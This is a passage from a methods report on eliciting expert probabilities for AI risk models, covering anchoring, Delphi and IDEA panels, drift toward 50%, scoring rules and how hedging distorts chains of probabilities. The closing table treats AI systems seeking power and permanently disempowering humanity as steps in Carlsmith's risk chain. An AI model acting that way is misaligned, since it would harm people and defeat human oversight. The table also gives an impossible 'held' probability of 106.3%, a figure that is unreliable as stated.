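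Removing every number would avoid biasing the experts but would also deprive them of useful information, so the analyst has to decide which numbers are informative enough to justify the bias they introduce. The best illustration of the need for caution is a survey in which answers changed by almost six orders of magnitude when the question included examples and an unfamiliar answer format.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

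The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited specialists in threats such as nuclear war and AI, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

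The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates outside the tournament. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 5%, close to the experts' figure, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute asked members of the same sample to complete the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". Before answering, they read ten examples, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million).

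| Median estimate for 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" question with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The first of these is a drop in log-odds from about −2.9 to −16.5, more than twice the distance between 5% and 95%.

In the follow-up, respondents wrote odds instead of percentages, saw a list of reference events that included some extremely rare ones, and were answering for a second time. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the format, the examples and having thought about the question before. Both medians are within a factor of three of the presidential example, as we would expect if respondents anchored on it. But people also tend to see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections, so the format alone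 might have suggested very different sizes of answer. A cleaner experiment would use four groups, one for each combination of format (odds or percentages) and example list (rare or common events).

The AI median was a similar fraction of the overall median in both formats, 40% when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. This is only suggestive, because medians from different distributions don't have to behave like parts of a whole, but it fits the idea that people kept a rough sense of how the risks compared and lost their sense of how large they were.

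Neither set of answers can be taken as what the public believes. The lower figure implies that human extinction this century is less likely than a given newborn becoming president, and 50 times less likely than a given person being killed by lightning. Few respondents would probably have accepted that comparison if asked. Respondents may have given the higher figure simply because it is a small number on a scale from 0 to 100. In a later post, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute described small probabilities as unstable in general, with people usually treating them as zero but overweighting them when asked to think about the possibility.

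The survey led a critic to ask whether the tournament's AI experts, who had worked in percentages, would also have given something like 1 in 50,000 under the other format. A member of the institute's staff, replying in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That seems right, and the critic agreed that the effect would be smaller, but pointed out that even a much smaller effect could be enormous. If the experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI fell by only three orders of magnitude, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

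### Earlier forecasts in the briefing

Critics also objected that the tournament's background material on AI listed earlier forecasts and surveys, with figures of 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. Four of the seven figures are 5%, and the experts' median was close to that, at 3%. One participant suspected that many others had treated a well-known estimate of 10% as the alarmist position and didn't want to go above it.

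The tournament's answers may have resembled those of the earlier surveys because both drew on much the same kind of people, as another commenter suggested. The commenter also recalled that forecasts had changed little between the start and the end. The superforecasters' answers also count against the objection. They had access to the same list as the experts, but their median for extinction from AI was 0.38%, about an eighth of the experts'. The list doesn't explain this gap unless superforecasters are better at resisting anchors, as the critic proposed.

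But low initial movement is weak evidence against anchoring by a briefing, because any anchor that experts saw before their first forecast would already have affected it. Settling the question would require a group that answered without seeing the list. The repeated 5% also deserves less weight than four independent measurements would if the people who produced those figures had read each other's work.

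### The Delphi method and the IDEA protocol

Most panels eventually show experts one another's answers, and the Delphi method is the standard way to do it. A facilitator sends out the questions, and each expert answers alone and gives reasons. The facilitator then returns an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity keeps experts from giving a senior colleague's answer more weight than the reasons for it justify. Having experts answer alone first also guards against the outsized influence that the first speaker can have in an open meeting.

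The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi in which the experts also talk to each other. The letters stand for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate. Murray and colleagues run it as follows:

1. Investigate: each expert receives the full risk model, information about the AI capabilities in question and background such as base rates and past incidents. She answers alone and writes down her reasons.
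2. Discuss: the analysts collate the answers, using medians so that outliers don't dominate the summary. They then bring the experts together and steer the conversation toward the largest disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert gets a summary of the discussion and answers again in private. She doesn't have to agree with anyone or change her number.
4. Aggregate: the analysts combine the second answers and give the experts a chance to comment on the result.

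For each estimate, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and her best guess, in that order, then says how confident she is, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the two limits. Our expert might answer 1%, 15%, 5% and 80%. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence, and the order probably helps. If she began with her best guess of 5%, it would serve as an anchor for both limits, and the range would tend to be too narrow.

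Letting the expert state her own confidence in a range is also easier than asking her for a range that is exactly 90% certain. The analyst must then account for that confidence. At 80%, there is a one-in-five chance that the truth lies outside the range, so 15% is not a maximum. But with the limits already on the page, a tired expert may settle on the midpoint, here 8%. She also sees the 50% at the bottom of the confidence scale before answering, which could influence the confidence she states.

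### What the second round can and can't remove

A second round should help with an anchor that affected only one person. If one expert has just read a survey that reported 20%, her answer will stand out, and discussing it may help her notice where it came from. A second round can do little about an anchor that everyone shares. Suppose five experts would each have said 2%, but all read the same forecast of 20% and moved a fifth of the way toward it. All five would say 5.6%, and their agreement would seem to confirm that figure.

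The group's median is also a new anchor. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 30%, and each then moves halfway to the median of 5% only because it is the median. Their second-round answers are 3%, 4.5%, 5%, 6.5% and 17.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, so the panel looks much more certain, even though the median is unchanged and nobody has learned anything. The mean has dropped from 9.6% to 7.3%, which matters if the analyst averages the answers.

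Experts may move toward the median for good reasons as well as to conform. The expert at 30% might have misread the question, in which case she should move. Written reasons help distinguish the two, since "I had left out the cost of entry" justifies a revision, while "I was rather high" only compares the estimate with the group's. New arguments also explain a shift in the median itself better than simple conformity does, though a persuasive speaker with a bad argument could shift it too.

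Seeing other people's numbers does not always produce agreement. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments in the tournament, with incentives to persuade, and that neither group materially moved the other. This is evidence against the worry that everyone drifts to the group's median, at least among people who arrive with firm opinions. It also gives no reason to expect discussion to undo an anchor from the briefing. One superforecaster complained that the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions, so a more focused discussion might have had more effect.

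On balance the second round is worth having, mainly because it catches mistakes and brings out missing facts. Analysts shouldn't count on it to remove anchoring, and they shouldn't treat the narrower spread as a measure of how much the panel knows.

### Nine experts on ransomware

SaferAI, the organisation behind the falsification test, used the IDEA protocol for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts covered one of the study's nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company by an organised criminal group, and language models took the place of experts in the other eight. The experts answered individually before and after an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters.

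The panel had to estimate how much AI would raise each part of the risk, such as the number of attackers or the chance that a particular step succeeds. For each of ten such factors, they considered five hacking tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated what the factor would be if each task in turn were the hardest an AI system could solve. Each of the 50 estimates had limits, a best guess, a confidence level and a written reason. SaferAI left out factors whose baseline was already 85% or more, since AI could not raise them much.

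The panel saw a baseline for each factor, an estimate of its value without AI, so that the experts' answers about the effect of AI would be comparable. Without a common baseline, one expert might picture attackers who succeed 30% of the time and another might picture 60%. But an error in the baseline can affect the result twice, as the starting point for measuring the increase and as an anchor for the new estimate. SaferAI acknowledges the risk of anchoring at an earlier stage, where experts reviewed finished baseline models and may have stayed too close to them. It suggests having several experts build their own models and then reach a consensus, which would cost more.

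The expert mentioned earlier, who seems to have overlooked the baseline and answered far below it, shows that an anchor has no effect unless the expert notices it. A form that displays the baseline beside the answer box and flags any answer below it would catch such slips, but it would also make the baseline a stronger anchor. Showing the flag only after the expert has answered avoids most of that problem.

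The expert who gave the same estimate for all five tasks under a factor may have anchored on the first answer, or may have believed it was right for all five. A written reason for each estimate should distinguish the two, unless the expert also repeated the same reason for each task.

The same influence may have affected the other experts' answers. Their estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the task, as they should, but SaferAI points out that the experts saw all five task descriptions at once, which may have encouraged a steady increase. An expert who has written 50% for one task and 60% for the next knows roughly what answer is expected for the third. Presenting the tasks separately, in random order, would test this but would produce more contradictions to resolve afterwards.

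SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's mean, as one might hope. The correlation averaged 0.38, ranging from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts evidently allowed for the chance that the others were right, but some hardly did. SaferAI notes that distance from the group's mean doesn't measure distance from the truth. If the baselines had misled all nine experts, being nearest the mean would not have made an expert's estimate more accurate.

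The workshop produced facts that could justify a revision, so experts had more than the median to go on. On the number of attackers, someone pointed out that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang isn't technical, since one gang, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others replied that newcomers could work alone and reuse old published code, which drew the objection that victims take known names more seriously.

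### What to show, and when

The best general rule is to collect experts' answers before showing them any number they could anchor on. An expert's first answer also anchors their second, but these anchors differ between experts and partly cancel out, while a number in the briefing pulls everyone toward the same value. The following order puts this rule into practice.

1. Start with definitions, mechanisms and descriptions of past incidents, without forecasts. Use practice questions on unrelated subjects, with true answers that range from very likely to extremely rare, and show each probability both ways, as in "5%, or 1 in 20".
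2. Ask for a private first estimate of the few quantities that matter most to the result. Doing this for all 50 estimates in a study like SaferAI's would exhaust the panel.
3. Show the baselines and other data, with their sources and the group that each figure describes. Then ask for the four-part estimate, lowest value first. Vary the order of similar questions between experts.
4. Ask each expert for a reason why the baseline might be wrong, and a reason why her own answer might be too high or too low.
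5. Begin the discussion with the reasons. Reveal the numbers afterwards, and show all of them, because a lone median is easier to copy.
6. Bring in earlier forecasts of the same event only now, if at all, and explain who made them and whether they were independent.
7. Collect the final answers in private, with a sentence on what caused any change, and keep every earlier version.

Some experts will already know the published forecasts, regardless of when the analyst presents them. After the first estimate, the analyst can still ask each expert which figures they had in mind.

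## Why answers drift toward 50%

An anchor can raise or lower an expert's answer, but answers also drift toward the middle of the scale without one, so small probabilities come out too high and large ones too low. This drift has four main causes. Some experts write "50" to mean that they don't know. Some have trouble turning what they know into a number and settle for a moderate one. Some make random errors, which don't cancel out. Others have a clear opinion but report a safer one.

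The average answer can be the same in all four cases. Suppose ten experts would each put the probability of catastrophe at 5% if nothing distorted their answers, but their actual answers average 9.5%.

| Cause | The ten answers | What else the analyst might notice |
|---|---|---|
| "Fifty-fifty" for "I don't know" | Nine say 5%, one says 50% | The 50% disappears on a different form |
| Uncertainty about the right number | Five say 7%, five say 12% | The less sure experts gave the higher answers |
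| Random error | 0%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% | The same experts answer differently a week later |
| Deliberate caution | Five say 9%, five say 10% | They would all bet as if it were 5% |

Using the median instead of the mean would recover the 5% in the first case but would still give about 10% in the other three.

### "Fifty-fifty" for "I don't know"

Suspiciously many survey respondents answer 50% when asked for the probability of a fairly unlikely event, such as dying of breast cancer. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) ran two studies of this "blip" and found that it vanished when the form offered a scale with explicit options instead of a blank space. People who really believed the probability was 50% should have chosen 50% on the scale too. The blank space apparently leads some people to use "fifty-fifty" as they would in conversation, where it can mean that they have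 no idea.

Bruine de Bruin and other colleagues followed this up in 2000 with a large sample of adolescents and adults. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers gave more 50s, as did people judging events they felt little control over. Asking what percentage of a population would experience an event, instead of how likely it was for one person, reduced the excess of 50s. Members of an AI panel are usually educated and numerate, which should help, but few can feel much control over a global catastrophe. There is also no population of catastrophes to ask about, so the closest substitute is to ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures the event happens.

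Some people who answer 50% mean it, so an analyst can't delete every 50. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, found a way to estimate how many of these answers don't reflect a settled opinion, using an American survey from 1999 to 2001. The survey asked people for the lowest and highest value that a $1,000 investment might have in a year, then for the probability that it would exceed various amounts. Someone who names $600 as the lowest possible value should be almost certain that the investment will be worth more than $500. If she answers 50%, she can't have had a settled opinion.

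By this test, at least 65% of the 50s carried no information. But 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, and most of the others were round numbers such as 20% or 85%. An expert who writes "10%" may therefore know as little as one who writes "50%", even though 10% looks more considered. The Health and Retirement Study, another American survey, has asked people who answer 50% to a question about share prices whether they think the two outcomes are equally likely or are just unsure. This follow-up question is the simplest way to identify this cause, though Gouret's evidence suggests that the analyst should ask it about other round numbers too.

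### Uncertainty about the right number

People with relevant knowledge may still be unsure what probability it supports. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) measured this doubt. In one experiment, a computer chose one of two bags of red and blue balls, using odds shown to the participants, and then drew one or more balls from the chosen bag. Participants gave the probability that the computer had chosen bag A, then stated how certain they were that the best possible answer lay within one percentage point of theirs. Someone who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%. Participants reported some uncertainty for 93% of their answers.

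The questions about the bags have correct answers, so the researchers could measure how closely people's answers tracked them. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, answers rose by about 7 points on average among people with no cognitive uncertainty, but by only 5 among people with a cognitive uncertainty of 50%.

These figures can be put into the pull-weight formula from the start of the report, r = (1−α)θ + αd, using the correct probability as θ because participants' private beliefs can't be observed. The slope, 1−α, is how far the answer r moves when θ moves by one point. A slope of 0.5 means that α is also 0.5, so half of each answer comes from the default, d. If the default is 50%, a correct answer of 5% becomes 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 50% = 27.5%, and a correct answer of 80% becomes 65%. The default can be estimated from the data. Enke and Graeber put it very close to 50% in the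 experiments on beliefs and at about 40% when people valued lotteries. They also raised the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, which should lower the default if people start from an even split, but the results were mixed.

A pull weight of 0.5 is very large, and it comes from members of the public solving unfamiliar puzzles. Experts working in their own field should be pulled less. The formula also fails near 0% and 100%. With α at 0.1 and a default of 50%, it implies that nobody could report less than 5%, even for a one-in-a-million event, but people clearly can give smaller numbers. Participants in the bag experiment were less uncertain when the correct answer was close to 0% or 100%. The pull weight therefore varies with the probability, and one measured on moderate probabilities may be much too high for a rare catastrophe.

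People who are unsure might simply prefer moderate answers. To test this, Enke and Graeber made some of the problems harder without changing the correct answers. They replaced the percentages with arithmetic, so that 10% might appear as "(7 × 6)/2 − 11". Cognitive uncertainty rose by 48% in the bag task, and the answers moved further toward the middle. In another version, they left the exact contents of the bags to chance, and uncertainty rose by 33% with a similar effect on the answers. This is good evidence that difficulty pulls answers toward the middle. Conditional questions with several parts may do the same, because they give an expert more to work out before she can answer.

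The same pattern appeared when 1,000 people forecast the stock market with no information from the researchers, a task closer to what risk panels do. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2024) then tested for it in 31 experiments on decisions as varied as saving, voting and forecasting, most of them proposed by other experts. In 93% of the experiments, people who were less certain responded less to the facts that should have determined their answer. Raising the payment tenfold made no meaningful difference, so paying experts more is unlikely to remove this bias, and asking simpler questions is more likely to help.

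### Random error

Random errors don't average out near the ends of a scale. Suppose an expert estimates a probability by recalling 100 similar cases and counting those in which the event happened. It happened in 5, but she misremembers one case in twenty of either kind. On average, she correctly counts 4.75 of the 5 real cases and wrongly counts 4.75 of the other 95, so she estimates 9.5% instead of 5%. Her estimate is too high because she has nineteen times as many opportunities to add a false case as to lose a true one.

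In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) propose that people estimate everyday probabilities by recalling cases, with random errors. If p is the true proportion and ε is the chance of misremembering a case, the average report is (1−2ε)p + ε. This is the pull-weight formula with α = 2ε and a default of 50%. When p and ε are both 5%, the average report is 9.5%. Asking the expert repeatedly, or asking more experts with the same error rate, makes that average more precise but does not bring it closer to 5%.

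The best evidence for the model comes from sums in which the errors should cancel. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Random error adds ε to each of the four estimates, but two estimates are added and two subtracted, so the total should still be zero on average. In two experiments, Costello and Watts found totals very close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. If people were relying on unrelated rules of thumb, there would be no reason to expect their errors to cancel so closely.

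The errors also cancel when an expert judges an event and its opposite. Probabilities of 5% and 95% become 9.5% and 90.5%, which still add up to 100%. The errors accumulate when there are more alternatives. If an expert with an error rate of 5% separately judges three kinds of catastrophe, the total will be 10 percentage points higher than her single estimate for all three together. The model could therefore also explain the excessive totals that support theory attributes to naming the parts of an event. It can hardly be the whole explanation, though, because the error rate would have to be 32% to produce the 164% total from the physicians in Tel Aviv, who judged four outcomes.

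Conditional probabilities are more complicated, because an estimate can move past 50% when the condition is rare. Costello and Watts (2016), in *A model of conditional probability judgment*, again found close agreement with probability theory where the errors should cancel, and departures from it elsewhere. To extend the memory example, suppose A happened in 5 of the 100 cases, and the expert again misremembers one in twenty. She will remember 9.5 cases as examples of A, but only half of them are. If B happens 60% of the time when A does, and 2% of the time otherwise, its true frequency among the cases she remembers as A is 31%. Misremembering B at the same rate brings her answer for P(B|A) to 33%, which is closer than the true 60% to the probability of B given "not A".

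If experts answer that way, the ordinary pull-weight formula is the wrong correction for conditional questions with rare conditions. In a rival theory, the Bayesian Sampler, people think of a few cases and then sensibly adjust toward the middle because a small sample can mislead. Powell (2023) explains in *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments* that the two theories make different average predictions for conditional probabilities, so further experiments with such questions could help decide between them.

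Random error can also make the same answers look both too cautious and too bold. Suppose half of all events have a 90% probability and the other half 10%. An expert knows which are which, but one time in ten she writes down the other figure by mistake. Her reports for the events that truly have a 90% probability average 82%, which looks underconfident. But only 82% of the events she rates at 90% happen, which looks overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and got both results from the same data, depending on whether they grouped the answers by objective or reported probability. An analyst who finds overconfidence in a calibration test therefore can't conclude that the experts' reports are more extreme than their beliefs.

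Repeating a few questions can help separate random error from caution, since a cautious expert should give the same safe answer twice. It is much less useful for separating random error from uncertainty about the right number. Enke and Graeber found that people who were less certain also gave more variable answers to repeated problems, with a correlation of about 0.3. Their formula fits equally well whether people always move partway toward 50% or sometimes answer at random, and they don't claim to know which is right.

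### How payment can encourage caution

Researchers often pay participants for accurate probabilities. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele survey these methods, which offer people a choice among gambles. An expert who dislikes gambling may therefore choose an answer that makes the payment safer. The best-known method is the quadratic scoring rule. One version pays $100 × (1 − (1−r)²) if the event happens and $100 × (1 − r²) if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability.

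An expert who believes 5% and reports 5% gets $9.75 if the event happens and $99.75 if it doesn't. Her expected payment is $95.25, and any other report lowers it. A small change lowers it only slightly, because the loss grows with the square of the distance from her belief. If she reports 10.5%, she gets $19.90 if the event happens and $98.90 if it doesn't, for an expected payment of $94.95. She gives up 30 cents on average but doubles her payment if the event happens, which someone averse to risk may prefer. For a person who values money by its square root, a common way to represent risk aversion, 10.5% is the best report.

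The binarized scoring rule is meant to remove this temptation. It uses the same formula but pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. If our expert reports 5%, she has a 9.75% chance of winning if the event happens and a 99.75% chance if it doesn't. Because she can only win the prize or not, the honest report gives her the best overall chance whatever her attitude to risk. Early experiments favoured this rule over the quadratic one, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, found the same when different people used each rule.

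People may still answer dishonestly under the binarized rule, even though it does better than the quadratic rule. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule by telling students the probability that a computer would select a red urn, such as 20%, and then asking them for that probability. All the students knew that honest answers gave them the best chance of an $8 prize, but some groups learned more than others about how the payment worked.

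| What students learned about the payment | Misreported a stated 50% | Misreported any other stated probability | Moved that probability toward 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chances of winning for each answer | 25% | 53% | 28% |
| The same, with a calculator for the overall chance | 22% | 40% | 17% |
| A description of the rule, without the chances | 20% | 28% | 11% |
| Only that honesty was best | 24% | 20% | 6% |

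Students who knew exactly how the payment worked were the least honest. Some said afterwards that they had chosen 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. Measured risk aversion didn't predict who would misreport, which is consistent with the theory behind the binarized rule. The students seem to have disliked a very low chance of winning in one of the two cases, even when avoiding it lowered their overall chance. The calculator helped, so some students had also failed to combine the two cases correctly.

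The pull was stronger for probabilities further from 50%. Danz and colleagues estimated a pull weight of 0.29 for stated probabilities of 20% and 80%, and 0.15 for 30% and 70%. At those weights, the average report would be about 29% for a stated 20%, and 33% for a stated 30%. The temptation to hedge grew toward the ends of the scale, whereas uncertainty in the bag experiment fell. This difference could help distinguish the two causes, although nobody in this comparison judged a probability below 20%.

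Another group was given no details of the payment at first and learned the chances of being paid gradually from feedback. Their share of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two, but in those last rounds most errors on probabilities other than 50% went toward 0% or 100%. This supports the claim that information about payment causes false reports, but not that the reports always move toward 50%.

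Danz and colleagues also measured real opinions by asking people how likely they were to have come first in an arithmetic contest. Men were about 15 points more confident than women who had performed similarly. Among people who saw the payment details, the gap was only 4 points and could have been due to chance. The men's answers had moved closer to the middle, which hid a real difference between the groups.

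The independent evidence is mixed. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the bias toward the centre by reanalysing the original data, without running the experiment on new people. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned a new test with 140 participants at a conference but got only eight, too few for a conclusive result.

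Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found much less misreporting. They asked for the probability of drawing a red marble when 12 of 20 were red. Among people answering alone, 97% of those who saw the binarized payments gave the correct 60%, as did 92% of those who had no payment details. Even under a rule that paid best for answering 0% or 100%, about 90% gave 60%. The researchers also read the chat messages of people who answered in pairs. They found little evidence of deliberate misreporting and attributed errors on hard questions to confusion.

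Healy and Kagel suspect that the earlier result depended on the screen's design. The Pittsburgh students clicked on a slider, with the stated probability in small print and the payments changing as they moved it, while the later participants typed a number. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so it is unclear which feature mattered. Still, both results support telling experts that honest answers serve them best and keeping the payment figures off the answer screen. Payment may not be worth the trouble, though. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon found in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* that elaborate payment rules don't always produce better answers than simply asking.

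### Reputation and blame

Most experts on a risk panel care more about their reputation than about a small payment. A wrong forecast of 95% is easier to remember than a wrong forecast of 70%, which the forecaster can defend by pointing out that she allowed for the other outcome. An expert who cares more about avoiding embarrassment than about getting credit therefore has a reason to move toward 50%, even without a payment.

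In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, but they expressed less certainty than their record justified. They were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policy, as we would expect if they feared blame. They were also more underconfident on harder forecasts, so part of the effect may have been real uncertainty. The analysts gave few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so the result can't be explained by people writing "50" to mean "I don't know".

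Professional caution can also push a probability away from 50%. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They compared earlier projections with later observations and concluded that scientists had been more likely to underestimate the effects of warming, such as sea-level rise, than to exaggerate them. They attributed this to professional norms of restraint and scepticism. A scientist who believes a disaster has a 20% probability but reports 10% to protect her reputation is understating the risk.

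An AI expert could face either pressure. If she believes 5%, she might say 10% to avoid seeming complacent, or 1% to avoid seeming alarmist, much as one participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suspected that others were reluctant to go above 10%. In the formula, her default is the answer her colleagues would find easiest to accept, which may be far from 50%. An analyst has to find out which mistake would embarrass the expert more before correcting for caution. Comparing named answers with anonymous ones would help, since anonymity shouldn't affect the other three causes.

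### When answers are too extreme

Many experiments find the opposite problem, overconfidence. People who say they are 90% sure of their answers to quiz questions are often right only 70% to 80% of the time. Some of that gap may come from random error, as with the expert who sometimes wrote down the wrong figure. Moore and Healy distinguish three forms of overconfidence: overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself compared with others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They found the last to be the most persistent, and it also matters most for probabilities.

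Even random error doesn't always make answers more moderate. *Probability Theory Plus Noise* (Costello and Watts, 2018) concludes that such error pulls estimates toward the centre when people judge how often something happens, but pushes them away from it when people infer from evidence which explanation is right. Competition can also make answers more extreme. When only the top places in a forecasting contest count, a well-judged moderate answer seldom wins. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) describes how forecasters trying to improve their rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

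David Tannenbaum, Craig Fox and Gülden Ülkümen reported in 2017 that people give probabilities closer to 50% when they regard an outcome as a matter of chance than when they regard it as knowable in principle. In one study, people judged basketball games between teams whose tournament rankings they knew. They largely agreed on what the rankings implied, but those who saw the games as more knowable gave more extreme answers. Across the experiments, more extreme answers distinguished likely from unlikely events better but could be less well calibrated.

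Experts can disagree about how predictable an AI catastrophe is. One may think that safety methods will either work or fail for reasons researchers could in principle discover, while another thinks the outcome depends on political accidents and the decisions of a few companies. The first would probably give a probability closer to 0% or 100% than the second, even if both had read the same evidence and found it equally persuasive. An analyst who saw only the second expert's moderate answer could easily mistake it for hedging.

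## What hedged answers do to tables and chains of conditional probabilities

A risk model combines each expert's answers, so a pull toward 50% in those answers can produce a very different error in the result. In a table, it makes one event seem to depend less on another than the expert believes. In a chain, it can make the final probability too low when the steps are above 50% and too high when they are below. Both effects come from applying the pull-weight formula more than once. For yes-or-no questions, the formula is r = (1−α)θ + α/2, where r is the expert's answer, θ is the probability the expert believes, and α is the weight of the pull toward 50%.

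### Weaker influences in a table

Suppose A is the event that an AI system has a dangerous ability, and B is the event that a safety test raises an alarm. An expert believes that P(B|A) is 90% and P(B|not A) is 10%. With a pull weight of α = 0.2, she reports 82% and 18%. The difference between her answers shrinks by a factor of 1−α, from 80 points to 64. Their ratio shrinks much more, from 9 to about 4.6.

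Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, each alarm multiplies the odds of A by that ratio. The results below assume that the probability of A is 5% before any tests and that the tests make their mistakes independently.

| Number of alarms | P(A) from held answers | P(A) from reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32% | 19% |
| Two | 81% | 52% |
| Three | 97% | 83% |

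A developer relying on the reported answers would undervalue the test. After two alarms, he would put the probability of the ability at about 50%, while the expert's beliefs imply 80%. A test without an alarm would lower his estimate only to 1.1%, instead of 0.6%.

The table uses an unhedged initial probability of 5%. If the expert hedges that too, she reports 14%, and a single alarm raises it to 43%, higher than the 32% her beliefs imply. Hedging can therefore make the model both understate the value of the evidence and overstate the danger.

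Hedging also makes interventions look less effective. The expert from the start of the report believed that preventing deployment of the AI system would cut the probability of catastrophe by 80%, from 5% to 1%. Her hedged answers, 9.5% and 5.9%, imply a cut of only 38%. The absolute reduction barely changes, from 4 to 3.6 percentage points, so an analyst should report both the relative and the absolute reduction.

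The loss grows when an intervention works through several variables. For example, a rule might make developers more likely to test their systems, which makes them more likely to find a fault, which makes them more likely to fix it. If each link raises the probability of the next event by 80 points, the rule raises the probability of a fix by 0.8³, or 51 points. With a pull weight of 0.2, each link appears to add only 64 points, and the rule appears to add only 0.64³, or 26 points.

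### Are Bayesian networks robust to this?

Research on medical diagnosis suggests that rough probabilities may be good enough. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (2013) reports that networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases still performed well when researchers added noise to their probabilities. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) repeated the test on several medical models, using random errors and errors that imitated overconfident and underconfident experts. Small errors again had minimal effect.

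Larger errors matter, and so does their direction. In *The Impact of Overconfidence Bias on Practical Accuracy of Bayesian Network Models*, Druzdzel and Onisko distorted the probabilities in a large network for diagnosing liver disorders. Its diagnoses lost more accuracy when the probabilities were underconfident, as hedged answers are, than when they were overconfident.

These studies offer little reassurance about estimates of catastrophic risk. A diagnosis can be correct even if the disease's probability is wrong, as long as the right disease ranks first, but a regulator who wants to know whether a risk is above 1% needs the probability itself. Hedging also pushes all the experts' answers toward the same point, so its errors are less likely than random ones to cancel out.

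### Chains and alternative routes

When a catastrophe requires every one of several steps, the model multiplies their conditional probabilities. Six steps at 90% each give a 53% chance of catastrophe. If the expert hedges toward 50% with a pull weight of 0.2, she reports each step at 82%, and the result falls to 30%. Six steps at 10% each give one in a million, but she reports each at 18%, and the result rises to about 34 in a million.

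Dividing the reported probability by the held one shows how much each step contributes to the error:

r/θ = (1−α) + α/(2θ)

The ratio of reported to held probability equals 1 when θ is 50%. With α at 0.2, it is 0.91 for a step at 90% and 1.8 for a step at 10%. It never falls below 0.9 but grows without limit as θ approaches zero, so the overstatement at one improbable step can outweigh the understatement at several probable ones. A chain of five steps at 90% and one at 10% has a probability of 5.9% on the held figures and 6.7% on the reported ones.

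Hedging shifts the result in a different direction again when any one of several routes is enough (an OR structure). Suppose there are six independent routes to catastrophe, each with a probability of 10%. Avoiding all six is a chain of six steps at 90%, so the probability of escape is 53% using the probabilities experts hold and 30% using the ones they report. Hedging therefore raises the calculated probability of catastrophe from 47% to 70%. With six routes at 1% each, it would rise from 6% to 50%, although the formula is least reliable for such small probabilities.

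With a panel that hedges toward 50%, an analyst who models catastrophe as the end of one long chain of events will thus tend to get a lower probability of catastrophe than one who lists many independent routes to it. Both models may be valid descriptions of the same beliefs.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain for AI risk is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each step is conditional on the ones before it. The last two columns show what Carlsmith would have believed if he had hedged with a pull weight of 0.1 or 0.2.

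| Step | Published | Held if α = 0.1 | Held if α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and understand power | 65% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 38.9% | 37.5% |
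| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 38.9% | 37.5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 106.3% |
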